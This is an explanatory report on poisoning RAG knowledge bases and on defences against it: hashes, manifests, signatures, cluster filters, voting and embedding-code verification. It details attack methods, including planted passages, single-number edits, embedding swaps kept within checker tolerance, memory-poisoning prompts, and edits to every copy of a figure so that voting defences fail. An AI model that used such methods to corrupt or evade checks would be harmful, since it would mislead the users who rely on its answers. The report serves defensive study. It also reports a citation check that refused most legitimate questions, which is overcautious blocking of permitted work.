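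Typos lowered accuracy by only 3.5 to 10 points, but the damaged articles still named the correct option, so a model could choose the right letter despite a wrong digit. An assistant answering from a hotel policy has no such options to choose from. If a figure in the policy changes from 140 to 410, this benchmark would class the change as factual corruption, whatever the cause.

### When clean and damaged text are mixed

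In the mixed condition, the retriever could choose from all versions of the articles. Damaged articles outnumbered clean ones by 12 to 1 and made up about 79% of the retrieved chunks, yet the models answered 74.7% to 95.0% of the questions correctly. These scores don't show that the models can resist a mostly false knowledge base, because most of the damaged chunks did not replace the correct answer with a wrong one. Articles with typos or off-topic sentences still named the correct option, and contradictory articles named both the correct option and a wrong one. If the four kinds of damage were equally common among the retrieved chunks, only about a fifth of all retrieved chunks gave the wrong option alone.

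The result for the mixed collection supports the earlier point about surviving evidence. Qwen3-32B scored 81.6% when correct text could still be retrieved, compared with 29.9% when factual corruption had removed it. But neither Qwen nor Sonnet 4 did better with the mixed collection than with no documents.

The researchers intended each kind of damage to represent a problem in ordinary companies. Factual corruption stands for a value left in place after a policy changed, and contradiction for sources that disagree. Typos stand for data-entry mistakes and for errors in optical character recognition (OCR), the software that reads scanned pages. Off-topic text stands for the clutter that builds up when people add documents but never remove them. On these results, a company with limited time should look for outdated and conflicting statements before it deals with clutter. The researchers caution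 against treating the rates as forecasts for a deployed system.

### Changed numbers in tax documents

Some defences compare embeddings to find planted text, assuming that it differs from established documents on the same subject. They are unlikely to detect a changed number, because it hardly changes the embedding. Patil has published two quite different versions of *RAGShield*, and the second is largely a response to this weakness.

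The earlier version, which combines digital signatures with embedding checks on new documents, blocked every attack that added documents to a collection of 500 Wikipedia passages. Patil then looked for a blind spot by replacing 20 of the passages with copies that differed by a single number, for instance 1789 instead of 1788. The embedding checks never ran on these copies because the existing collection was assumed to be sound, and the attack succeeded for 17.5% of the 200 test questions. Patil describes this as a complete failure to detect the edits. The success rate is probably this low only because most questions did not retrieve an edited passage. With 4% of passages edited and k = 5, the formula for random edits gives 18.5%. Patil's proposed remedies include comparing each document's hash, a short fingerprint of its content, with a saved copy.

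The later version compares individual claims. Software extracts each figure and what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single taxpayer, and saves both in a registry. If a retrieved passage disagrees with the other sources, the system replaces it with a trusted passage that has the agreed value. The system also keeps a calendar of when agencies normally publish new figures and raises an alert if a figure changes at another time.

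Patil tested this version on 2,742 passages from IRS documents with 430 attacks made from their contents. The attacks added passages, edited existing ones, or changed the year a figure applied to. A check using only embeddings missed 81.6% of them, while the claim check missed none (the 95% interval runs up to 1%). Patil also reports a range of 79% to 90% for embedding-based defences on a separate synthetic collection of 1,012 passages. That range includes three published defences that Patil rebuilt from their descriptions, so the original software might do better.

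The perfect score came from an IRS test that covered only claims appearing in two or more passages, whereas many company rules appear in just one. Patil says the method suits fields where several independent sources report the same values and those values change on a predictable schedule. Tax thresholds fit that description much better than a hotel limit does.

A large enough set of edits can also corrupt the registry. Once most sources give the false figure, the system treats it as the agreed value and may flag the correct passage as suspicious. In a separate test with three sources per claim, detection fell from 83.3% when all three were correct to 45.8% when all three were false. Careful bulk edits, or a faulty script that alters every page in the same way, would make every source for a claim false.

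The extraction step is weaker than the comparison. When an attacker knew how the system worked, 43 of 139 attempts succeeded, all because the software failed to read the altered figure. For example, it can't read numbers spelled out in words, which honest authors also use. The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. Patil found none in 100 ordinary Wikipedia passages, but these contained no government figures, so the system had nothing to compare. Price lists would be a harder test, because two figures for the same item may legitimately differ between cities or years.

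### Has anyone done this to a real assistant?

Nobody seems to have documented a malicious mass edit of a deployed RAG knowledge base. In the McKinsey case, CodeWall claimed write access to a production database but reported no altered documents.

The nearest real campaign added to assistants' memories. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) describes research by Microsoft, which collected 50 different prompts linked to 31 organisations in 14 industries over 60 days. When a user clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on one of the organisations' websites, the prompt instructed the user's assistant to remember a particular company or site as a trusted source. The aim was promotion. Microsoft's researchers observed attempts but did not establish how many changed later answers. Kasabji told IT Pro that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely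 and that most demonstrations come from security researchers.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that quiet edits are rare. A false hotel limit looks like an ordinary mistake, and a company that traced one to a saboteur would have little reason to publish that. But quiet edits may be rare because attackers who gain write access have better uses for it. The attacker who took over LiteLLM's repositories could have rewritten documentation but went after passwords instead.

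## Hashes, signatures and control over what enters the index

The simplest protection against false documents is to limit who can put text into the index. Employees need to read what the assistant retrieves, but only the ingestion program and a few administrators need to write to the index. This separation achieves little by itself, because the ingestion program copies whatever any of the 300 employees has written on the Lisbon page. The company also has to restrict who can edit the source documents.

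OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, recommends "permission-aware" stores, which return a document only to people allowed to see it. These mainly protect confidentiality. Every employee may read the travel policy, so such a store would still return the altered version to them.

### Review before ingestion

Schneider (2026), in *RAG security*, advises companies to treat documents like code, which programmers usually have a colleague read before it is used. Schneider, a consultant who sells security assessments, reports that teams often accept documents without checking them because they are internal.

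Reviewers need to see the text that ingestion extracts, which can differ from the visible page. OWASP gives the example of a CV with instructions to the model in white letters on a white background. Reviewers also need to approve a fixed version, because if the author can edit the page between approval and ingestion, the assistant may use text that no reviewer has read.

Software can do some of this work, but it is poor at spotting a changed fact. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, tested a small model that detects contradictions between statements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.18, because it classified near-copies with one altered fact as agreeing with the original. A simpler check for near-copies with small edits scored 0.998, but an attacker can evade it by rewording the whole passage. It would presumably also flag most honest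 corrections.

### One changed digit and the manifest

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code called a digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest has 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share a digest.

A file containing only the character 1 has a digest beginning 6b86b273. If the 1 is replaced with a 4, the digest begins 4b227777. The two digests match in only 5 of 64 positions, about as many as expected by chance. Changing 140 to 440 in the travel policy alters its digest just as thoroughly but would hardly move its embedding. For this reason, Patil proposed comparing hashes after RAGShield's embedding checks had missed numeric edits.

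A manifest lists every approved document with its digest. When a reviewer approves a document, a program computes its digest and records it in the manifest. Before each ingestion run, the program recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest, so it can detect edited, missing or unapproved documents.

If the manifest is in the same shared folder as the documents, a saboteur can change 140 to 440, run the same public hash function on the new file and paste the result into the manifest. The comparison then succeeds, because computing a digest requires no secret. *Caleta* (2026), a design for running language models locally, states that the security of the comparison depends on how the expected digest was obtained. Nobody who can edit the documents should be able to write to the manifest or change the program that checks it. An ingestion program that updates the manifest from whatever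 files it finds has the same weakness, because it will record a false page as the approved one.

A manifest of source files also doesn't reveal direct edits to the stored chunks. To detect those, the company needs to hash the chunks and their metadata at ingestion and later check the index against those hashes.

### Signatures, logs, Merkle trees and snapshots

A digital signature links a digest to a key. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A saboteur without the private key can't make a valid signature for an altered page, so the signature can safely accompany the document. The facts on the page may still be wrong, because, as *Beyond the Document* (2026) notes, a signature authenticates only the signed statement. An old version's signature also remains valid, so somebody could replace the current travel policy with last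 year's. Update systems guard against this with version numbers that may only increase.

In an append-only log, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it, so changing entry 40 breaks the link to entry 41. Whoever controls the whole log could recalculate every later entry, so the company should keep the latest digest somewhere else, for example with an outside auditor. The log then shows the order of recorded changes and exposes attempts to rewrite it, but it doesn't show changes made without being logged.

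A Merkle tree lets a program check that one chunk belongs to the approved set without reading the other chunks. To build the tree, a program hashes each chunk, joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single digest, the root, remains. For 15,000 chunks this takes 14 rounds. Checking a chunk then requires only 14 other digests (448 bytes) and the root.

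*TrustRAG* (2026) describes a protocol by Shukla and Joshi that attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to each retrieved chunk. The assistant makes a claim only if all its supporting chunks pass verification, and otherwise abstains. The proof shows that a chunk is unmodified, but not that the retriever should have chosen it. *TrustRAG* also mentions VeriRAG, a separate proposal for checking the retrieval step.

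A versioned snapshot is a fixed copy of the entire index. The company can use it to check what the assistant could have retrieved on a given date, and to restore the index to that version. The snapshot also includes any false pages that were in the index that day.

### Changes that pass the checks

These checks compare text with a version that somebody accepted earlier. If a clerk mistakenly typed 410 into the travel policy before its first approval, the manifest contains the digest of that page, and the page passes every time. The control may also delay the repair, because an employee who notices the mistake can no longer correct it directly.

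An authorised insider can also pass the signature check, because the personnel officer can sign a false limit with a genuine key. Requiring a second signature makes this harder, since the officer then needs an accomplice or a colleague who signs without checking.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis use signed packages of documents in which one key is enough to add text, but changing or deleting existing text requires several editors. Together with checks on hashes, version order and revoked keys, this rule helped block all 12 update attacks they built to break the package's rules. But a single key holder can still add a false page, and the experiments on PoisonedRAG and its successors show how much one or a few added texts can change an assistant's answers.

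Documents signed with a stolen key also pass the signature check. Once the company learns of the theft, it must revoke the key and work out which earlier signatures to trust. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, proposes that an authority sign each embedding together with the text's digest, the time and the author's identity. The assistant would discard anything that fails the check. A false page that the authority has signed would still pass, so the survey overstates the method when it offers it as a way to eliminate poisoning.

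A strict check can reject legitimate changes. Suppose the personnel department raises the limit to 150 euros but nobody updates the manifest. The check rejects the new page, and the assistant either keeps answering 140 from the old copy or loses the policy and relies on the Lisbon page. If this happens every week, administrators will be tempted to approve mismatches without reading them.

Derived text causes a different problem because its digest doesn't show whether its sources have changed. If the assistant wrote a summary while the policy contained the figure 410, the summary will still match its digest after somebody corrects the policy. The company would need to record the digests of the documents behind each summary or cached answer. A program could then discard any derived text whose sources are no longer approved.

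### Intact text with the wrong embedding

The retriever selects chunks by comparing embeddings, and the model then reads their text. If someone replaces only a chunk's embedding, the text can still pass a hash check while the chunk is retrieved for the wrong questions or missed for the right ones. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the text-vector integrity gap in their study of offline assistants that receive signed packages of text and precomputed embeddings. Publishers include the embeddings because small devices compute them slowly. In the researchers' earlier work, a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages.

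The signature covers the embeddings but doesn't show that they match the text. An attacker who controls the publisher could leave the travel policy's text unchanged but give it an embedding far from those of any question about hotels.

The obvious check is to compute each embedding again from its text. However, the result varies slightly with the hardware and even with how many texts the computer processes at once. Most checkers would therefore have to accept any embedding within some small angle, α, of their own, and an attacker can use all of that angle. For a question q, let θ_g be the angle between the question and the correct passage, and θ_c the angle between the question and its closest competitor. The difference is the margin:

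m(q) = θ_c − θ_g.

An attacker who turns the competitor towards the question by α ranks it first whenever m(q) < α. The share of questions at risk is therefore the share with margins smaller than α. The researchers call this the margin law, and its predictions exactly matched the results of their simulated attacks. A company can calculate its own exposure from its index and a log of past questions, without running an attack.

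In the hotel example, the policy scored 0.83 and the Lisbon page 0.79, which correspond to angles of 33.9 and 37.8 degrees, a difference of 3.9 degrees. A check that accepts cosines of 0.999 or more allows a change of 2.6 degrees, which is too small to swap them, but a threshold of 0.99 allows 8.1 degrees, which is enough. The policy would still be in the prompt, in second place. But an attacker could also turn the policy's vector away from the question by 8.1 degrees and turn those of the finance announcement and the expenses FAQ towards it, which would drop the policy to fourth place and out of the prompt.

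The table shows the share of questions at risk for two encoders on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages. It includes only questions for which the correct passage originally ranked first.

| Lowest cosine accepted | Angle allowed | At risk, BGE-M3 | At risk, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
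| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

The researchers needed a threshold as loose as the last one to accept 99.9% of honest embeddings when one side ran MiniLM in a faster, less precise 8-bit form. The figures assume that the attacker knows the exact question. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could hijack 4.5% of questions with BGE-M3 and 2.3% with MiniLM at a threshold of 0.999, and 81.2% and 44.0% at 0.904.

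### Why compressed embeddings are harder to check

Vector databases often compress embeddings to save memory. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of a fixed set of levels (256 in the 8-bit version). Product quantisation cuts the embedding into pieces and replaces each piece with the ID of the closest entry in a shared codebook. Binary storage keeps only the sign of each number. A checker that decodes a compressed embedding gets an approximation, so its tolerance must also allow for compression error.

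| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit scalar quantisation | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit scalar quantisation | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 41–47° | 100% |

The ranges cover five collections and both encoders. They apply to each question separately, and no single altered index would hijack all of those questions at once. At the smallest tolerances, much of the apparent risk comes from exact duplicates in the collections, and swapping a document for its own copy is harmless.

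Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested an attack on a product-quantised index of 57,638 documents in FAISS, an open-source search library. For each of 60 target questions, they changed the stored code of one irrelevant document. All 60 altered codes passed the tolerance check, and the chosen document ranked first for 25% of the questions (95% interval 16–37%). A better search for codes might have raised that figure.

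They also measured the effect on answers, using a small language model on the Raspberry Pi. They added a note stating that the requested information wasn't in the collection and gave it an embedding as close to each question as the check allowed. With a threshold of 0.904, the note reached the prompt for 94 of 100 questions, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. Most of the lost answers became refusals. With a threshold of 0.999, the note reached the prompt for only 2 questions, and 74% of answers were correct. Getting an unrelated note into the prompt is evidently much harder than swapping two close competitors. They assumed that the note had passed review, but a careful reviewer might well have stopped it.

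### Code-level verification

In the researchers' solution, the checker computes the embedding from the text, compresses it with the database's codebook and compares the resulting codes with the stored ones. Each code covers a range of values, so tiny differences between machines usually don't affect the result. When a value falls so close to a boundary that such a difference could change its code, the checker also accepts the neighbouring code but replaces it with its own, so the publisher cannot influence the final embedding.

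This method detected all 60 altered codes in the FAISS test. After calibration, it also accepted every honest embedding in the samples on all three hardware platforms. A check requiring identical codes would have rejected up to 9% of honest embeddings in the 8-bit format. If the checker accepted neighbouring codes without overwriting them, an attacker could hijack at most 0.16% of questions.

A checker could skip the comparison and overwrite all the stored codes. Retrieval would be just as safe, but nobody would learn that someone had tampered with the index.

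The main drawback is the time needed to recompute every embedding. On an Apple M2 laptop's processor, MiniLM took 277 seconds for 57,638 documents, and the larger BGE-M3 took 966 seconds for 5,000. At those rates, the 15,000 chunks of the company in our example would take between about one minute and 50 minutes, which is short enough for a nightly job. The extra computation is more of a problem on a small device such as the Raspberry Pi, where checking eight passages a second slowed the language model by 23% to 31%.

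Code-level verification detects only mismatches between text and embeddings. If somebody changes 140 to 410 and computes a new embedding from the changed text, the page passes. The checker also needs a trustworthy encoder and codebook, and it doesn't cover the graphs of links between embeddings that many databases use to speed up searches. The tests used two encoders and only English text. Both researchers work for a company that sells software in this area, though they have published their code and data.

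Companies that compute all their own embeddings during ingestion are less exposed, though they still need to guard against direct edits to the database.

### What common vector databases provide

Vendors don't seem to include such checks. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) compared the documentation of seven widely used products. All have or inherit login controls and encrypted connections except FAISS, a library that developers build into their own software. The table shows the features relevant to integrity.

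| Product | Log of who accessed the data | Check that stored embeddings are unaltered | Proof of an embedding's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinecone, Weaviate | Yes | No | No |
| Qdrant, Milvus | Available, but not on by default | No | No |
| Chroma | No | No | No |
| pgvector | Inherited from the PostgreSQL database | No | No |
| FAISS | Not applicable | No | No |

Wanger describes the access logs as records of who queried what, and found no product with a tamper-evident record of changes made after ingestion. Wanger's survey dates from May 2026, so vendors may have added such a record since. It also covers only built-in features, and a company can build its own. Wanger has an interest in reporting this gap, because the same paper proposes a tool to fill it. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise finds that vector databases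 often hold little information about how far to trust their contents.

Wanger's tool, VectorPin, signs each embedding together with a digest of its text and the name of the encoder. It can distinguish a changed embedding from a changed text or a substituted encoder. Wanger acknowledges that it fails if an attacker has the signing key or submits a malicious embedding at ingestion. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis address the second case by checking whether the embedding fits the text.

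### What official guidance recommends

OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses advises companies to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, validate it, and regularly audit the knowledge base for poisoning and hidden text. It also recommends reviewing combined datasets and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It doesn't explain how to verify that an embedding matches its text. OWASP published a new edition of its list in August 2026, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that these weaknesses are still on it, in ninth place.

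The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five agencies from the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote joint guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems. They recommend using hashes to detect changes in storage and transit, and keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. They want curators to sign original versions, and anyone who makes a revision to sign it. They also recommend checking for false or malicious material before ingestion and signing the dataset at that point.

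The advice on signatures explicitly mentions data for training and fine-tuning. Applying it to a RAG knowledge base is a reasonable extension, but the agencies don't spell it out. For technical detail they refer to standards from NIST, the US standards institute, including SP 800-53 for general security controls and FIPS 204 and 205 for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. A company can follow all of the agencies' recommendations and still have the wrong hotel limit in its index.

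### Delay, labour and sources that nobody signs

Suppose employees change 40 documents a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. The reviews take more than three hours a day, and five minutes may not be enough to check a price list. If approval takes two days, the assistant also gives outdated answers for two days after every change. For a correction to a safety notice, that delay could do more harm than an unreviewed edit.

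A company can reduce the work by reviewing only official pages and admitting wiki pages labeled as unreviewed. The label helps only if the retriever or the model uses it, since an unreviewed page can otherwise outrank an official one. It is probably best to start with documents that are the only source for a figure, because no other page can reveal an error in them.

Public web pages are harder to protect because their authors rarely sign them and a hash comparison flags every legitimate update. For web collections, the joint guidance suggests freezing edits before a snapshot for long enough that reviewers can catch false ones. A company can similarly wait a few days before ingesting a changed page, which gives the site's moderators time to revert a bad edit.

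For pages crawled from the open web, the agencies recommend trusting a statement only when many different sites repeat it. They advise organisations that can't check such material not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. That advice is strict for an assistant like Ask Astro, which gets much of its value from forum threads and bug reports. The answer to an obscure technical question may appear only in a single post by a stranger.

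## Defences that act when a question is answered

Checks at ingestion let some false pages through, so developers add defences that run after the retriever selects passages. Most of these compare the passages with one another, either to find a planted text that stands out or to outvote it. The comparisons only work if some of the retrieved passages are correct, so they fail when someone has edited every copy of a figure.

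### Filtering suspicious passages

A filter removes suspect passages before the model reads them. The simplest filters, such as perplexity filters, judge each passage alone. A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is to a language model, in the hope that planted text is less predictable. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which such a filter did worse than guessing against PoisonedRAG, because a language model had written the planted texts and they read fluently. FilterRAG, proposed in 2025, uses other statistical differences between planted and genuine passages, but its evaluation did not include an attacker who knew which differences it measures.

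Other filters look for groups of similar passages. TrustRAG, a 2025 filter that shares its name with the signature protocol described earlier, clusters the retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes suspicious clusters. The language model then assesses any remaining inconsistencies.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also relies on clusters. It reports that several planted texts supporting one false answer have unusually similar embeddings. In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted texts were closer to one another than to the genuine passages.

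GuardRAG first retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five. If two are almost identical, with a cosine of at least 0.98, it drops the lower-ranked one. It then measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest jump between one and the next. The midpoint of that jump sets how close passages must be to count as a group, so the threshold adapts to each question. (If the midpoint exceeds a fixed cap, GuardRAG forms no groups.) Finally, it scores every group of three or more passages:

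suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre.

The defence removes the group with the highest score, and the model answers from the rest. When half of the ten passages were PoisonedRAG texts, the attack succeeded on an average of 0.8% to 8.0% of questions across six models, depending on the dataset.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to detect if the retriever returns only a few planted texts, and that genuine passages can look like a coordinated attack if they agree closely. When they added paraphrases of correct passages to an untampered set, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. GuardRAG could therefore remove three correct pages that give the hotel limit as 140 euros and keep one altered page that gives it as 410.

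Their threat model also assumes that the attacker adds a limited number of passages and leaves existing documents alone. If somebody has edited every page that gives the limit, removing those pages doesn't restore the correct figure.

### Answering from separate passages

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the model one passage or small group of passages at a time and combines the separate answers, without identifying which passage is false. A false passage can then affect only the answer drawn from it. In an ordinary prompt, which contains all the passages together, a planted text like CorruptRAG's can also discredit the others.

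A majority vote shows where RobustRAG's guarantee comes from, though its rules for combining answers are more elaborate. Suppose the retriever returns five passages that all give the hotel limit as 140 euros. If an attacker corrupts one passage, 140 still wins four to one, whatever the corrupted passage contains. An attacker who wants the answer to be 410 would have to corrupt three passages to win the vote three to two.

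More generally, let a be the number of clean passages that yield the correct answer and b the number that yield the most common wrong one. An attacker who controls m passages can at worst take m votes from the correct answer and give them all to the wrong one. The correct answer is safe if

a − m > b + m, or m < (a − b)/2.

With a = 5 and b = 0, the vote tolerates up to two corrupted passages. This guarantee is stronger than a good result against known attacks, because it covers any text an attacker could write. But it holds only if m stays within that limit, which the vote cannot check. In the earlier example of bulk edits, where somebody altered all 12 chunks about hotel limits, the vote would be five to zero for 410 and would look more convincing than the four-to-one vote for the correct figure.

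The guarantee can also fail when very few documents contain the answer. If only the travel policy gives the limit, a = 1 and the vote tolerates no corruption. For most of the questions Zhang and colleagues examined, a was at most 2. With a = 2 and b = 0, one corrupted passage is enough for a tie. Isolation must also make some questions harder even when no document is corrupted, since the model can't combine facts from passages it processes separately.

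ReliabilityRAG adds a ranking to this approach. According to *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026), the system draws an answer from each passage, then chooses the largest set of answers in which no two contradict each other, taking the passages' ranks into account. This assumes that rank is related to reliability, as it may be when a search engine ranks reputable sites higher. An in-place edit undermines that assumption, because an altered travel policy keeps its top rank.

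Jiao and colleagues compared these defences against the same attack on three datasets. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-2-13B, an older open-weight model.

| Defence | 3 of 10 passages planted | 5 of 10 passages planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| RobustRAG | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 12–18% | 30–48% |
| GuardRAG | 3–12% | 2–8% |

The middle two defences weaken as the planted share approaches half, as expected from the vote arithmetic. GuardRAG does slightly better with five planted texts than with three, because a larger cluster is easier to find. But its developers ran the comparison and chose a coordinated attack of the kind it was built to detect. A single planted text can't form a group of three, so GuardRAG would have no planted group to remove.

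### Credibility labels and further evidence

A developer can also give the model a credibility label for each source, for instance by marking the travel policy as official and the Lisbon page as an employee's notes. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) cites an experiment in which Liang and colleagues added such labels to a knowledge base, and the success rate of their attack fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. The remaining attacks worked because the retriever still returned the labelled texts and the model could still base its answer on them.

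The label describes where a text came from, so it doesn't change when somebody alters a trusted page. In a badly managed system the label could help the attacker, because the model would use the official page's false 410 rather than a colleague's correct 140.

Socrates-RAG searches for evidence that would settle a conflict between passages. Suppose the first passages give both 140 and 410. The system lists both as candidate answers, identifies a fact that would decide between them, such as which finance circular is in force, and searches for it. If the result names a circular, the system can search again using that name. It then answers with citations or abstains. A fixed rule also withholds any answer unless the cited pages include either a decisive record that states the answer directly, or an intermediate record and the final record it points to.

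Zhao and colleagues tested this on 48 invented cases, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Each case began with several pages supporting the same false answer, while the decisive record was elsewhere in the knowledge base. Socrates-RAG answered 45 cases correctly (93.8%), compared with 38 (79.2%) for the same model writing ordinary search queries. Both solved all 24 cases that needed one search. Of the other 24, which needed two, Socrates-RAG solved 21 and ordinary searching solved 14. Socrates-RAG also produced nearly twice as much model output.

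On the same cases, RobustRAG gave a wrong answer every time, while TrustRAG gave a wrong answer half the time and abstained on the rest. Zhao and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, because the initial passages lacked the decisive record and neither defence searches further.

They also state that no search policy can recover a fact that is absent from the knowledge base. If somebody has changed the limit in every document, there is no correct record to find and no conflict between passages to prompt a search for one.

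### Three layers in TriShieldRAG

If each defence has a weakness, combining several may seem safer. TriShieldRAG has three layers. The first scores each document for signs of planted text, such as repetitive wording, and blocks those that score too high. The second calculates a trust score for every remaining passage,

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance,

where consistency measures how much wording a passage shares with the others. It drops passages below 0.35. In the third layer, three models from different companies read the surviving passages, and the system accepts an answer if enough of them agree. If they disagree, it discards the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and takes a second vote.

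The second layer can never drop a document from a fully trusted source, because such a document scores at least 0.45. Mohanty and colleagues present this as protection for genuine documents, but it also protects an altered travel policy from a trusted source. They state that TriShieldRAG isn't designed to catch a legitimate-looking document whose numbers someone has changed.

They also state that the second and third layers work only while planted passages are a minority of those retrieved. They had calculated that the consistency score would start to favour planted passages once these exceeded half of the retrieved passages. The measured limits were 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. Planted passages that repeat one claim can share more wording than independently written ones do, so they may dominate the score before they are a majority. A company can't assume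 any limit without measuring it on its own documents.

On Natural Questions, with the first layer bypassed, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when one of the five passages was planted, 42% with two and 99% with all five. With all five planted, the three models' answers agreed slightly more than when every passage was clean (0.96 against 0.94). Different companies had trained the models, but all three received the same false text. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that separating the passages, as RobustRAG does, gives more independence than using several models. Their third layer also needs up to six model calls per question, compared with one for an undefended assistant.

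### An assistant for UK building regulations

He's November 2026 master's thesis tests a layered defence in a setting closer to a company's documents than trivia questions are. It covers one system, one language model and one index, and the same person wrote the questions and analysed the results. But He registered the hypotheses, tests and thresholds before the first attack, and reports several results that contradicted the hypotheses.

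The system was LightRAG, an open-source program that retrieves chunks of text and also uses a knowledge graph. During ingestion, a language model extracts the things a document mentions and the relationships between them, and writes a short description of each. The prompt can contain both chunks and descriptions. He indexed the UK government's official guidance on building regulations and its accompanying manual, which produced 850 chunks and 22,751 relationships.

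He wrote 150 questions about matters such as the width of escape stairs and the height of guard rails. An attack counted as successful only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct value and was not a refusal. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%).

That is far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for PoisonedRAG, on which He modelled the attack. The planted passages reached the prompt almost every time, so retrieval doesn't explain the difference. LightRAG was set to read up to 20 chunks, and the correct ones usually remained beside the planted ones. The planted ones made up about 42% of the cited sources. Even so, the correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers. Many of the other failures gave neither the correct value nor the planted one.

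He expected an attack aimed at the knowledge graph to do better, but it succeeded for only 22 questions. All the defence tests used this weaker attack, so they don't show how the defences would have performed against the passages that succeeded for 22% of the questions.

### The eight configurations

He built three defensive layers. A manifest filter gives low scores to chunks from documents that aren't on an approved list. A graph check compares numbers in the graph with a table of official values and removes relationships that contradict the table. A citation check uses a small model to test whether the cited text supports each sentence of the answer. If any sentence fails, the check replaces the answer with advice to consult the original. Each layer can be on or off, which gives eight configurations.

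He ran all eight on an index with planted texts for 72 of the questions and none for the other 78. Refusals count as wrong answers in the "correct" columns.

| Layers switched on | Attack success | Refused, targeted questions | Correct, targeted questions | Correct, untouched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
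| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Manifest and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Manifest and citation | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph and citation | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | about 26% |

(The last figure in the table follows from He's totals and counts individual answers. The others in that column count a question as correct if most of its three answers were.)

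He had required a defence to bring attack success below 7.9%, half the undefended rate. Six of the seven defended configurations met this requirement, but the four with the citation check did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the targeted questions. These four also refused untouched questions, on which switching on the citation check alone lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 15.4%.

The citation check never found a contradiction in this batch of tests. It withheld answers because it couldn't confirm them. The main reason seems to be that LightRAG's references identify whole files, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A check that received the exact supporting passage might do much better, so these results are weak evidence about citation checking in general.

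The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half the questions, and the check left the planted chunks in the prompt. Those chunks also included false claims about when a rule applies, which can't be checked against a table of numbers.

The manifest filter did well, and in a separate test on a clean index it left accuracy unchanged, though the statistical margin only just met He's requirement. A variant that used the graph differently lost 32 points. The filter had little effect on accuracy partly because every genuine chunk came from an approved document and received the same bonus.

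The layers also interfered with one another. The manifest filter alone raised accuracy on targeted questions by 43.5 points, but it added only 14.8 points when the citation check was already on, because that check still withheld correct answers. Testing each layer separately and adding up the gains would have given a badly wrong estimate of their combined effect.

### What bypassed the manifest filter

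A manifest filter should also block honest documents that nobody has approved yet. To measure this effect, He indexed a genuine 2026 amendment without adding it to the manifest and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 with it indexed but unapproved, and 16 with it approved.

The filter appeared to have no drawbacks only because it failed to stop the amendment. He examined the prompts for 16 of the questions and found the amendment's wording in the graph descriptions for 14 of them, but never in the chunks. None of the three layers inspects these descriptions. A language model merges them from several documents, and LightRAG keeps no record of which document contributed what.

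False claims reached the model by the same route. In the few attacks that succeeded despite the filter, the answers cited no planted chunk. He examined the prompts for two such questions, three times each, and found the false claim in the graph descriptions every time. A company with a system like this needs to enforce its manifest before ingestion builds the graph. If it filters chunks only when someone asks a question, text from an unapproved document can still reach the model.

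### Wrong answers that sound certain

Since some false answers get past the defences, it would help users if the assistant's wording showed when an answer was uncertain. One study counted answers that used firm words such as "must" or "shall" without any hedging. Planted text lowered accuracy among answered questions by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of firmly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points. Wrong answers were at least as likely to be firmly worded as correct ones, though only 16 answers were wrong outright, too few for a precise comparison.

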